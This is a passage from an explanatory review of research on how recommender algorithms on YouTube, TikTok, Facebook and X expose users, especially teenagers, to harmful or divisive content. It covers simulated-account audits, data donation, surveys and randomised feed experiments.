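As of 2026, YouTube displays the crisis panels for search terms such as "ed inspo" (eating-disorder inspiration), according to *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (Gutelle, 2026). But in the British test, none of the harmful videos that YouTube recommended had a panel, while some less worrying videos about diet and body image did.

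One possible explanation is that YouTube uses the same detection system to attach panels and to keep harmful videos out of its recommendations. If so, panels can't warn viewers about the harmful videos that still get recommended, because the system has failed to recognise those videos.

### Can users steer YouTube?

An audit can also be an experiment. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) tested whether software on the user's device could make YouTube's later recommendations safer. The experiment had 18 conditions, with 1,000 simulated accounts in each.

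Each account first watched about 100 videos for 30 seconds each. Depending on the condition, 0%, 25% or 50% of them contained harmful content, defined as physical harm, sexual harm, or hate and harassment. In each of the 30 rounds that followed, YouTube recommended a list of videos, and the software either left the list alone, ranked the videos most likely to be harmful last (downranking), or swapped harmful videos for harmless ones (replacement). The account then picked a video at random, with a higher chance for those near the top. The recommendations came from YouTube's homepage in half of the conditions and from the Up Next panel in the other half.

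The accounts without any intervention were the controls. On the homepage, the share of harmful videos in YouTube's original lists changed as follows between the start and the end, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training videos | No intervention | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

The controls were essential for judging the effect of downranking. Accounts that had trained on 50% harmful videos and used downranking had a fall of 3.1 points, but more than half of that fall would have happened without downranking. Accounts that had trained on no harmful videos and used downranking had a small rise, but the controls had a larger one, so the rise does not show that downranking failed.

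The overall effect was small. At the end, 4.16% of recommendations were harmful with an intervention and 4.70% without one, or about one fewer harmful video in every 185. Only 0.93% of Up Next recommendations were harmful without an intervention, so there was little to improve. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on physical harm, sexual harm or hate when they examined each separately.

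Li and colleagues conclude that downranking works better than replacement. This is true of the lists YouTube produced, which they measured, but users would see the modified lists. Replacement removes every video that the software recognises as harmful, while downranking only moves those videos further down the page. Someone who wants to avoid them now would do better with replacement, even if downranking does more to change what YouTube recommends later.

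The study also used the same classifier, which reads only titles and descriptions, to choose which videos to move and to measure the results. If the classifier mistakes boxing matches for violence, downranking will reduce the number of boxing matches, and this will be counted as a reduction in harm. False alarms matter most for Up Next, where the classifier flagged fewer than 1% of videos.

### Do scripted accounts create the demand they measure?

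The most common objection to these audits is that a recommender is supposed to respond to its users' interests. On this view, researchers who program an account to watch every diet video to the end should expect to get more diet videos, and their results reflect the behavior they programmed.

A December 2026 test of TikTok is open to this objection. The campaign group behind the YouTube audits, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, set up six accounts for fictitious 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. The researchers paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building for two hours, and collected 6,781 recommended posts (Faisal, 2026, *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos...*). "Looksmaxxing" means trying to improve one's looks, sometimes by dangerous methods.

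*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that one simulated TikTok account received a harmful looksmaxxing post within eight minutes, and another received content about suicide or self-harm within five. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. Recommendations of suicide and self-harm content became 19 times as common after the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety.

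The 19-fold increase reflects both TikTok's response and the researchers' decision to make the accounts behave more anxiously. To separate the two, the researchers would need matching accounts whose behavior stayed the same, since the share might have risen over time anyway. They would also need to know how real anxious boys behave. A boy might scroll past a disturbing video that the script would pause on.

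The objection is much weaker against the finding that a quarter of the posts broke TikTok's rules. Those rules apply even to users who seem interested in such posts, and the most interested teenagers may be the ones who most need protection. An audit can therefore show that a platform fails to enforce its rules for a certain kind of user, even if the auditors don't know how many such users exist. The objection is strongest against claims that the recommender changes what people watch. One example is the claim that recommenders lead users into rabbit holes, which the European Commission has investigated under the Digital Services Act.

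### Counterfactual bots

Testing such a claim requires knowing what a user would have watched without following the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) devised a way to approximate this in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*. Their bots copied the viewing histories of real people:

1. Several bots watch the same first part of one person's history, so that YouTube learns the same tastes from each.
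2. One bot then continues with the videos that the person really watched.
3. The others stop copying the person and choose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first video.
4. The researchers compare how partisan the two sets of videos are.

effect of relying on recommendations = partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos − partisanship of the person's videos

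Suppose 60% of the videos a person watches next are highly partisan, compared with 40% of the rule-following bot's videos. The bot started with the same history as the person, so the extra 20 percentage points must come from the person's own choices, such as searching for a favorite channel or picking the most partisan of the recommended videos.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots that relied on recommendations watched, on average, less partisan content than the people they had copied. The gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. In a second experiment, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. YouTube's sidebar stopped reflecting their earlier taste after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. The researchers concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences.

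This is good evidence that YouTube doesn't routinely lead moderate viewers into political extremism. But the design can't fully separate viewers' own preferences from the recommender's influence. The copied histories came from people who had used YouTube for years, and its recommendations may have helped form the tastes treated in the study as their own. The result is also an average, and it concerns partisan videos, so it may not hold for videos about eating disorders or self-harm.

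Later audits suggest that the moderating effect may also expose some users to more harmful videos. Li and colleagues' accounts also chose videos by a rule, but there was no real person to compare them with. Without any intervention, harmful recommendations on the homepage fell for accounts with the most harmful histories but rose for accounts with clean ones. Both results would make sense if the recommender moves everyone's recommendations towards the platform's typical mix of videos. A heavy viewer of violent videos would then see fewer of them, but a child with a clean history would see more.

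In the TikTok audit, moderation depended on the topic. The vaccine accounts would have engaged with more videos on their side of the debate, but TikTok recommended few of them. The politics accounts followed the same rules and received thousands of political videos. A finding about partisan videos on YouTube therefore may not apply to another subject on another platform.

### Would the same audit give the same result?

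Audits of TikTok have reached opposite conclusions about its political bias. Pecher and colleagues found a tilt to the left in January 2026, while an earlier audit they cite found that TikTok favored Republican content during the 2024 presidential race, even for accounts trained on left-leaning videos. Both could be correct, because TikTok, its videos and the news all changed between the two audits.

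In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Pecher's, tried to repeat earlier audits with simulated accounts. This was difficult because the platform and its content had changed and the original papers had weaknesses, so the team had to adapt the methods. The earlier findings often held only for a short time. A one-off audit is best read as a measurement of the platform at one point in time, so a regulator who wants to know whether a platform has improved needs a series of audits that use the same method. The YouTube tests of 2024 and 2026 are valuable for this reason, despite their simple design.

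The evidence also comes from a small part of the world. The review *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) found that the field concentrates on Western countries, especially the United States, and relies disproportionately on English-language data. The accounts in the audits described here were also mostly in the United States, Britain or the EU. Errors may well be more common elsewhere, because companies have less labelled data for training filters in smaller languages. Li and colleagues cite a study of YouTube in Amharic, an Ethiopian language. The study's title quotes a user who searched for a religious song and got sexual content instead.

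Language models could make audits cheaper to repeat and to extend to other languages. Older audits often relied on crude rules, such as watching any video with a certain hashtag. In Pecher and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read each video's title, description and transcript, and decided whether the video matched the account's topic and views. On 350 videos that people had labelled, it identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time. It identified the stance correctly for 90–100% of the 50 videos on each topic. Including the transcripts raised accuracy on stance by about 6%.

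GPT-4.1 also produced the labels that the researchers counted, so its mistakes could go unnoticed. If it mistakes a parody of a flat-earth video for a sincere one, the account will like the parody, TikTok will recommend more parodies, and the researchers will count them as flat-earth content. Having people or a different model label a sample of videos from the live feed would reveal such errors.

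The model also only classified videos as matching or not. The researchers' script then played every matching video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Real users rarely respond so consistently. They get bored, change their minds and put down the phone. A more capable agent could imitate a bored or anxious teenager, but its behavior would reflect what the model had learned about teenagers, and researchers could check its accuracy only against records from real accounts.

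## Data and reports from real users

To learn how many people have feeds like those of simulated accounts, researchers need to know what real people saw. Platforms hold the records but are sharing less data with researchers, according to *Misinformed about misinformation*, a commentary on the study of false content online. So researchers often turn to users instead.

### Donated files, browser extensions and surveys

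In data donation, users give researchers their own platform records. European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) used this method to examine compulsive use of TikTok. Participants requested their file in the app and later uploaded it to a website that removed private messages and IP addresses.

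A TikTok file lists links to the videos that the person watched. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used these lists to infer how long people watched most videos, but found that the files' records of likes and shares were incomplete. The files don't contain the videos themselves, so researchers can't watch any that TikTok has since deleted. TikTok presumably deletes harmful videos more often than harmless ones, so the videos that remain may make a feed look safer than it was.

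Few people complete a data donation. Of the 1,590 TikTok users surveyed for the study of compulsive use, 430 signed up to donate their data and 203 of those never came back, so at most 14% of those surveyed donated. The researchers suspect that privacy worries deterred people. People who have watched many self-harm videos may be especially reluctant to share that history, in which case the donated data would understate the problem.

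A browser extension records what a website displays while the user browses, including recommendations the user ignores. But it usually works only on a computer, so it misses what people see in phone apps. The people who install it are also mainly those who don't mind being monitored, and they may browse more carefully while it is running.

Surveys can reach people who would do neither of these things. They can also cover harms that logs don't record, such as feeling worse about one's body. But people forget, misjudge or conceal what happened to them. In figures collected in Children and Screens' *Social Media Youth Mental Health Research at a Glance* (2026), 28% of teenagers said social media had a positive effect on them, but only 11% said so of their peers. Teenagers may notice harm to others more readily than harm to themselves. Surveys also can't establish what caused a harm, as Pew Research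 Center's *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (2025) acknowledges of its own survey.

### A small group with most of the exposure

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument from such data in a *Nature* review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They argued that most people see little false or extremist content, and that a small group who look for it see most of it. They blamed the impression that exposure is widespread partly on large numbers quoted without the total amount of content people see. For example, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

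The studies they reviewed found very uneven exposure:

| Content | Share of people | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 election | 1% | 80% |
| Tweets by Russian influence accounts | 1% | 70% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content in the US, 2016–19 | Under 1% | 85% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, July–December 2020 | 6.3% | 79.8% |

Exposure to this kind of content on real platforms is much closer to the invented case in which 1% of users see all the harmful items than to the one in which everyone sees a few. The users who see it often held strong views already. Viewers of extremist YouTube channels, for instance, were more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand.

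Budak and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the evidence. Most of the studies judged whole websites or channels rather than individual items, and most lacked data on what people saw inside apps. Nearly all came from the United States and Western Europe. Exposure may be higher elsewhere, since Facebook spent 3.2 million hours working against false or misleading content in 2020, but only 13% of that time went to material from outside the United States.

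Other researchers reject the reassuring conclusion. In another Nature commentary, described by Scientific American, they argued that misinformation is an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. The two sides agree more than this suggests, because low average exposure is compatible with serious harm. On a platform with a billion users, 1% is ten million people. Budak and colleagues themselves want platforms to publish figures for the most exposed users and to be held accountable for what those users see.

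Newer data support the low average for political falsehoods. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an audit with simulated accounts, compared political videos with known misinformation and found a close match for less than 1% of the videos on each side. This method would miss uncatalogued falsehoods.

Exposure seems less concentrated for harms to teenagers' wellbeing, which the Nature review left out. In Meta's internal study, the 19% of teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies accounted for an estimated 43% of the views of content related to eating disorders. Other teenagers accounted for more than half of the views, so a policy aimed only at a tiny fringe would miss much of the exposure.

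### Recommendations, links and subscriptions

Budak and colleagues also argued that people's own demand explains more of this exposure than algorithms do. In one study of YouTube, 41% of views of far-right videos came from links on other websites, while 36% came directly after another YouTube video. In a second study, many viewers of extremist channels subscribed to them or arrived from fringe sites, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to such channels.

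The 0.4% figure is the share of recommendations that led to extremist videos. It does not measure how much extremist viewing came from recommendations. Suppose people follow a million recommendations and 4,000 lead to extremist videos. If people watch 40,000 extremist videos in all, recommendations account for 10% of that viewing, but if they watch only 5,000, recommendations account for 80%. The 36% figure is more useful, but it may include people who moved from one video to the next through a channel's own page.

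These results may not apply to TikTok, where people rely almost entirely on recommendations, as the 2024 election audit points out. Subscriptions and outside links can explain little of what they see. Demand still matters, but the recommender infers it from behavior such as pausing on a video, which is a much weaker sign of intent than subscribing to a channel. A teenager may stare at a shocking clip for ten seconds without having sought it out.

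### American teenagers' bad experiences

A survey of American teenagers gives the most detailed recent comparison of platforms. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*, asked 13- to 17-year-olds about the previous four weeks on 20 platforms, including email and text messaging. The weighted sample of 482 came from a panel recruited by random sampling, which avoids the worst problem of volunteer studies. The survey builds on one that Meta ran internally and that the whistleblower Arturo Béjar brought to light in 2023, according to Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026), in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*

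| Experience in the past four weeks | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Saw unwanted sexual images | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Saw violent imagery | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Saw content encouraging self-harm | 9.6% | 5.1% |

*Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) reports that about 29% of girls and 16% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts or messages. More teenagers reported in-person bullying than bullying on any single platform.

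Unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat, while Instagram tended to have more disturbing images and more content that made teenagers feel worse about themselves. TikTok users were the most likely to blame the platform for lost sleep, at 42.8%, compared with 28.3% of Instagram users, 11.3% of people who text and 0.6% of people who use email. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan, 2026) reports that YouTube did much better than TikTok and Instagram on both sleep and unfavorable comparison with others.

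YouTube also runs on recommendations, so its result is evidence that a recommender doesn't have to produce TikTok's level of lost sleep. But the survey can't show how much of the difference comes from the ranking, since the platforms also differ in their videos, features and uses. In a separate survey of 1,458 teenagers by Pew Research Center (2026), about eight in ten TikTok users called entertainment a major reason for using it, more than for Instagram or Snapchat, so teenagers may simply be more likely to use TikTok in bed. Surveys of this kind also don't separate images that a recommender chose from images that a classmate sent, and recommenders probably have little to do with many of the unwanted messages on Snapchat.

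The sample is also small for comparing 20 platforms. If half of the teenagers use a platform, a figure near 43% has a margin of error of at least six points, and a harm reported by 5% of those users was reported by about 12 people. The gap between TikTok and Instagram on sleep is large enough to be real, but smaller gaps may be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues found no significant link between parental controls and harm. This is weak evidence that the controls fail, because some parents probably switch them on after something has gone wrong.

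Some of the researchers have taken public positions about social media. Jonathan Haidt wants under-16s kept off it, and Ravi Iyer testified as an expert witness in a trial involving Meta. Another author, Jeff Hancock, considers social media only one of many causes of teenagers' poor mental health. Because they agreed on a questionnaire, it is less likely that one side designed it to suit its case.

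### What Twitter's ranking added

Surveys work better for judging a recommender when researchers know exactly which items people are rating. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey with a browser extension to compare two Twitter (now X) timelines for the same people. The study included 806 American adults and took place in February 2023.

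The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and covered the page so the user couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant then rated these tweets, about 20 of them, in random order and without being told which timeline they came from. Because each participant rated both timelines, differences between people can't explain the results.

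The table shows the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings varied in the chronological timeline. A difference of 0.2 is commonly considered small, and 0.5 medium.

| Rating | Engagement-ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a rival political group | +0.24 |
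| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked selection very slightly more overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. In Twitter's own randomised tests, however, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled this gap between engagement and considered preference, which appears here mainly in politics.

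Participants might have misjudged how angry an author was, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the tweets' content, with similar results. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Rating 20 tweets one by one also differs from ordinary scrolling, and the study can't show whether anyone's opinion of the other side stayed lower the next day. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so the comparison may understate the ranking's total effect.

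One possible remedy is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, from about 20 tweets per person, the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline.

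When users wanted two tweets equally and the researchers ranked the less hostile one first, hostility fell sharply without displacing tweets from the other side. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it is a poor indicator of what a platform could do with its full supply.

### Do YouTube's buttons work?

Platforms already let people say what they don't want to see. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether YouTube responds to this feedback. They worked for Mozilla, which had earlier collected reports of harmful recommendations in a study with 37,380 YouTube users. User reports are a poor measure of how common a harm is, but the 2022 study also included a randomised experiment.

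Mozilla's RegretsReporter extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* explains that the button sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the user's group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In a control group, the button did nothing.

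The Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* describes a study of 22,722 volunteers and about 568 million recommended videos. Researchers reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos and also used a machine-learning model. They found that none of the four user signals, including the dislike button, effectively stopped unwanted recommendations. One participant complained that even blocked sources eventually came back.

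The result is from 2022, and YouTube may have changed its system since. It also depends on what users mean when they click. Someone who presses "Not interested" on a video about a war may be tired of that video, that channel or all videos about the war, and YouTube has to guess which. Recommending a similar video the next day is a failure only if the user meant all videos about the war.

Later tests with simulated accounts also found that users have limited control. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), TikTok accounts that avoided mental-health videos saw far fewer of them, but still received some potentially harmful ones. Accounts that had searched for help and kept watching supportive videos also received potentially harmful ones. Li and colleagues' software for YouTube, which didn't press the site's buttons, also had only a small effect.

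### Where real users and simulated accounts disagree

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking made timelines more partisan, while the counterfactual bots on YouTube watched less partisan videos when they followed recommendations. Despite the apparent conflict, these findings may both be correct, because the platforms differ and the studies used different baselines. The Twitter study compared ranked timelines with the latest tweets from followed accounts, while the YouTube study compared recommendations with the videos people chose themselves. A recommender can be more partisan than a neutral sample of someone's subscriptions and still be less partisan than that person's own choices.

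The larger conflict is over how much harmful content teenagers see. In the 2024 YouTube audit, about 5% of the videos recommended beside eating-disorder videos contained material on suicide or self-harm. The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). At a 5% rate, that user would see four or five such videos a day, or about 126 in four weeks. Yet fewer than one in ten of the surveyed teenagers recalled seeing, over four weeks, any content that encouraged self-harm.

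Part of the gap comes from definitions and memory, but most of it probably comes from differences in who is watching, since many teenagers never open the eating-disorder videos that the YouTube audit started from. Scripted accounts behave more simply than real users, so *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes its results as "upper-bound claims" about what the algorithm can serve, not estimates of what real users see.

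The company could truthfully report a tiny prevalence even if the audit correctly described some teenagers' feeds. Suppose that 1% of teenagers have feeds as bad as the one in the audit, with 126 self-harm videos each in four weeks, and that the rest see none. Prevalence among teenagers is then only 0.05%, and a survey of 482 teenagers would include about five of those affected.

Neither an audit nor a survey of this size can show whether the true share is 0.1%, 1% or several percent. Donated records could, if enough teenagers took part, but researchers would need parental consent and would have to persuade the most affected teenagers to reveal what they had watched.

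## Randomised experiments on live feeds

Donated records and surveys can show what people saw, but rarely how it affected them. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning people to different feeds, so that teenagers who already feel bad about their bodies, for example, are equally likely to get either feed.

Companies constantly run randomised experiments on their feeds, known as A/B tests, but they seldom publish results on anything except engagement. Outsiders who want to measure attitudes or wellbeing need their own way to change real people's feeds. They can work with the platform, though *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's CSMaP research center, notes that platforms rarely agree. They can also recruit volunteers to install a browser extension, which needs no permission from the company and intercepts and rearranges the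 platform's posts before they appear on the screen.

### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known collaboration took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta agreed to reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta could not censor the findings.

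Three experiments each changed one feature of the feed for three months. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological feed, another removed reshared posts, and the third showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that people who switched to the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Their attitudes, including affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party and its supporters), did not change significantly. The other two experiments found no significant effect on polarisation either.

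The samples were big enough to detect an average change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so a large average effect over those months is very unlikely, though a change smaller than 0.03 could have gone undetected. The participants had also been using the ranked feed before the experiment, so the comparison measured the effect of leaving it, which may differ from the effect of starting to use it.

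### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Meta changed the control feed while the experiment was running. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures, many meant to slow false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures.

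Only twelve of the measures have been described publicly. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely the software rated it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 30% likely lost 30% of its distribution. Others demoted news publishers with low quality ratings and posts that matched keywords for voter-fraud claims. Meta withdrew the keyword measure on November 30 and several others in early December. The experiment ran until December 23, so the feed that the chronological group was compared with changed during the experiment.

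Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate how much this mattered. Between November 2020 and March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

Even if the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, they would explain only part of the gap. For every 100 views of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. Without the measures it would have had about 78 (59 divided by 0.76), still fewer than 100. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and covered different periods. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

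The original researchers stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is fair, but readers could not learn from it that the ranking system had changed during the study. The null result on attitudes still holds for the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but it is weaker evidence about the feed in an ordinary month, when the emergency measures are off.

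Critics have also accused the project of being too hard on Facebook. A companion paper concluded that the ranking increased political segregation in the news people saw, but a letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), argued that the data showed no such increase overall.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions in a later experiment on X. X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed, so the researchers could pay people to stay on one of them without needing the company's help or an extension to change the feeds.

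The researchers recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov in July 2023. About 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, and 4,965 people completed a second survey about seven weeks later. This amounts to two experiments, one measuring the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the other measuring the effect of switching it off for the remaining 3,759.

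The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
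| Does not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All of the effects in the first column and none in the second are statistically significant. For example, switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on that question could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points.

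Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events and found that people who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. Switching to or from the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation. In the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), Hodler suggests that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

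### Why switching off did not undo the shift

The effects of switching the algorithm on and off differ, although a significant result next to an insignificant one doesn't always show this. If switching it off reversed its influence, people who did so should have moved about 0.12 standard deviations to the left. They moved 0.02 to the right, and the margin of error leaves room for a leftward shift of only about 0.03.

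Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. At the start of the study, 784 participants ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, and 599 ran it at the end. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0% and 33.0%. Political activists wrote 21.5% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the ranked one. News outlets wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one.

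Some people who switched to the ranked feed then followed the conservative activists it showed them. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them. The researchers checked participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers found no significant change for people who had switched the algorithm off.

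This would also help explain the null result on Facebook, where people who left the algorithm kept their friends, groups and pages. But no participant on X switched the algorithm on and later off again. The researchers inferred persistence by comparing two groups that had chosen different feeds before the study. These groups may differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they see. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry. The data on followed accounts also cover fewer than half of the participants, and the experiment did not test whether following those accounts changed people's opinions.

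The political direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted engaging content, which happened to be more conservative at that time and place. The same ranking could favor the left elsewhere. X has since replaced the ranking model, so the 2026 feed may not have the same tilt.

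A move to the right isn't an error in itself, and many of the people who moved might endorse it. It's easier to call the loss of news a wrongful exclusion, because the participants had chosen to follow those news outlets and the ranked feed more than halved the outlets' share of what they saw.

### Reranking hostile posts

A browser extension can change one feature of a feed, whereas switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes thousands at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an extension to change how many hostile political posts people saw on X during the 2024 presidential campaign.

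A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention. After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones from other participants' feeds for others. Each group had its own control group. The changes lasted seven days, and 1,256 people completed the study.

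Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The two effects on warmth are almost the same size, although the first group's exposure changed about four times as much. Adding a hostile post may affect people more than removing one, or the inserted posts may have been more potent because the researchers chose ones that matched the reader's own politics. The estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right. The confidence interval for the first group's effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it only just excludes zero. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final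 survey.

The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants received $20. They knew that their feeds would change but not how. Someone who guessed the purpose might have given the answers the researchers hoped for, but this probably had little influence on the results, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

The versions of the paper differ on whether reranking reduced engagement with the platform. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent or in likes and reposts. The version in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found a small drop. According to ScienceBlog, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw.

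### Five alternative rankers

A week on one platform leaves open whether a company could run such a feed permanently. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed new ranking algorithms, tested that over a much longer period. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used an extension to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They divided 9,386 people between an unchanged feed and five alternatives:

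| Ranker | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
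| Add News | Inserted posts on topics of interest to the user from 95 credible news sources of varied politics |

Across all five rankers, the main measure of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Part of this change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement. Two rankers had significant effects individually: "Add News" (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042).

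The effects on time spent were small and differed by platform. Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If a company has already tuned its feed to maximise time spent, any change by outsiders should reduce that time. The gain on X suggests that its ranking could still be improved for time spent, so a less divisive feed need not reduce usage.

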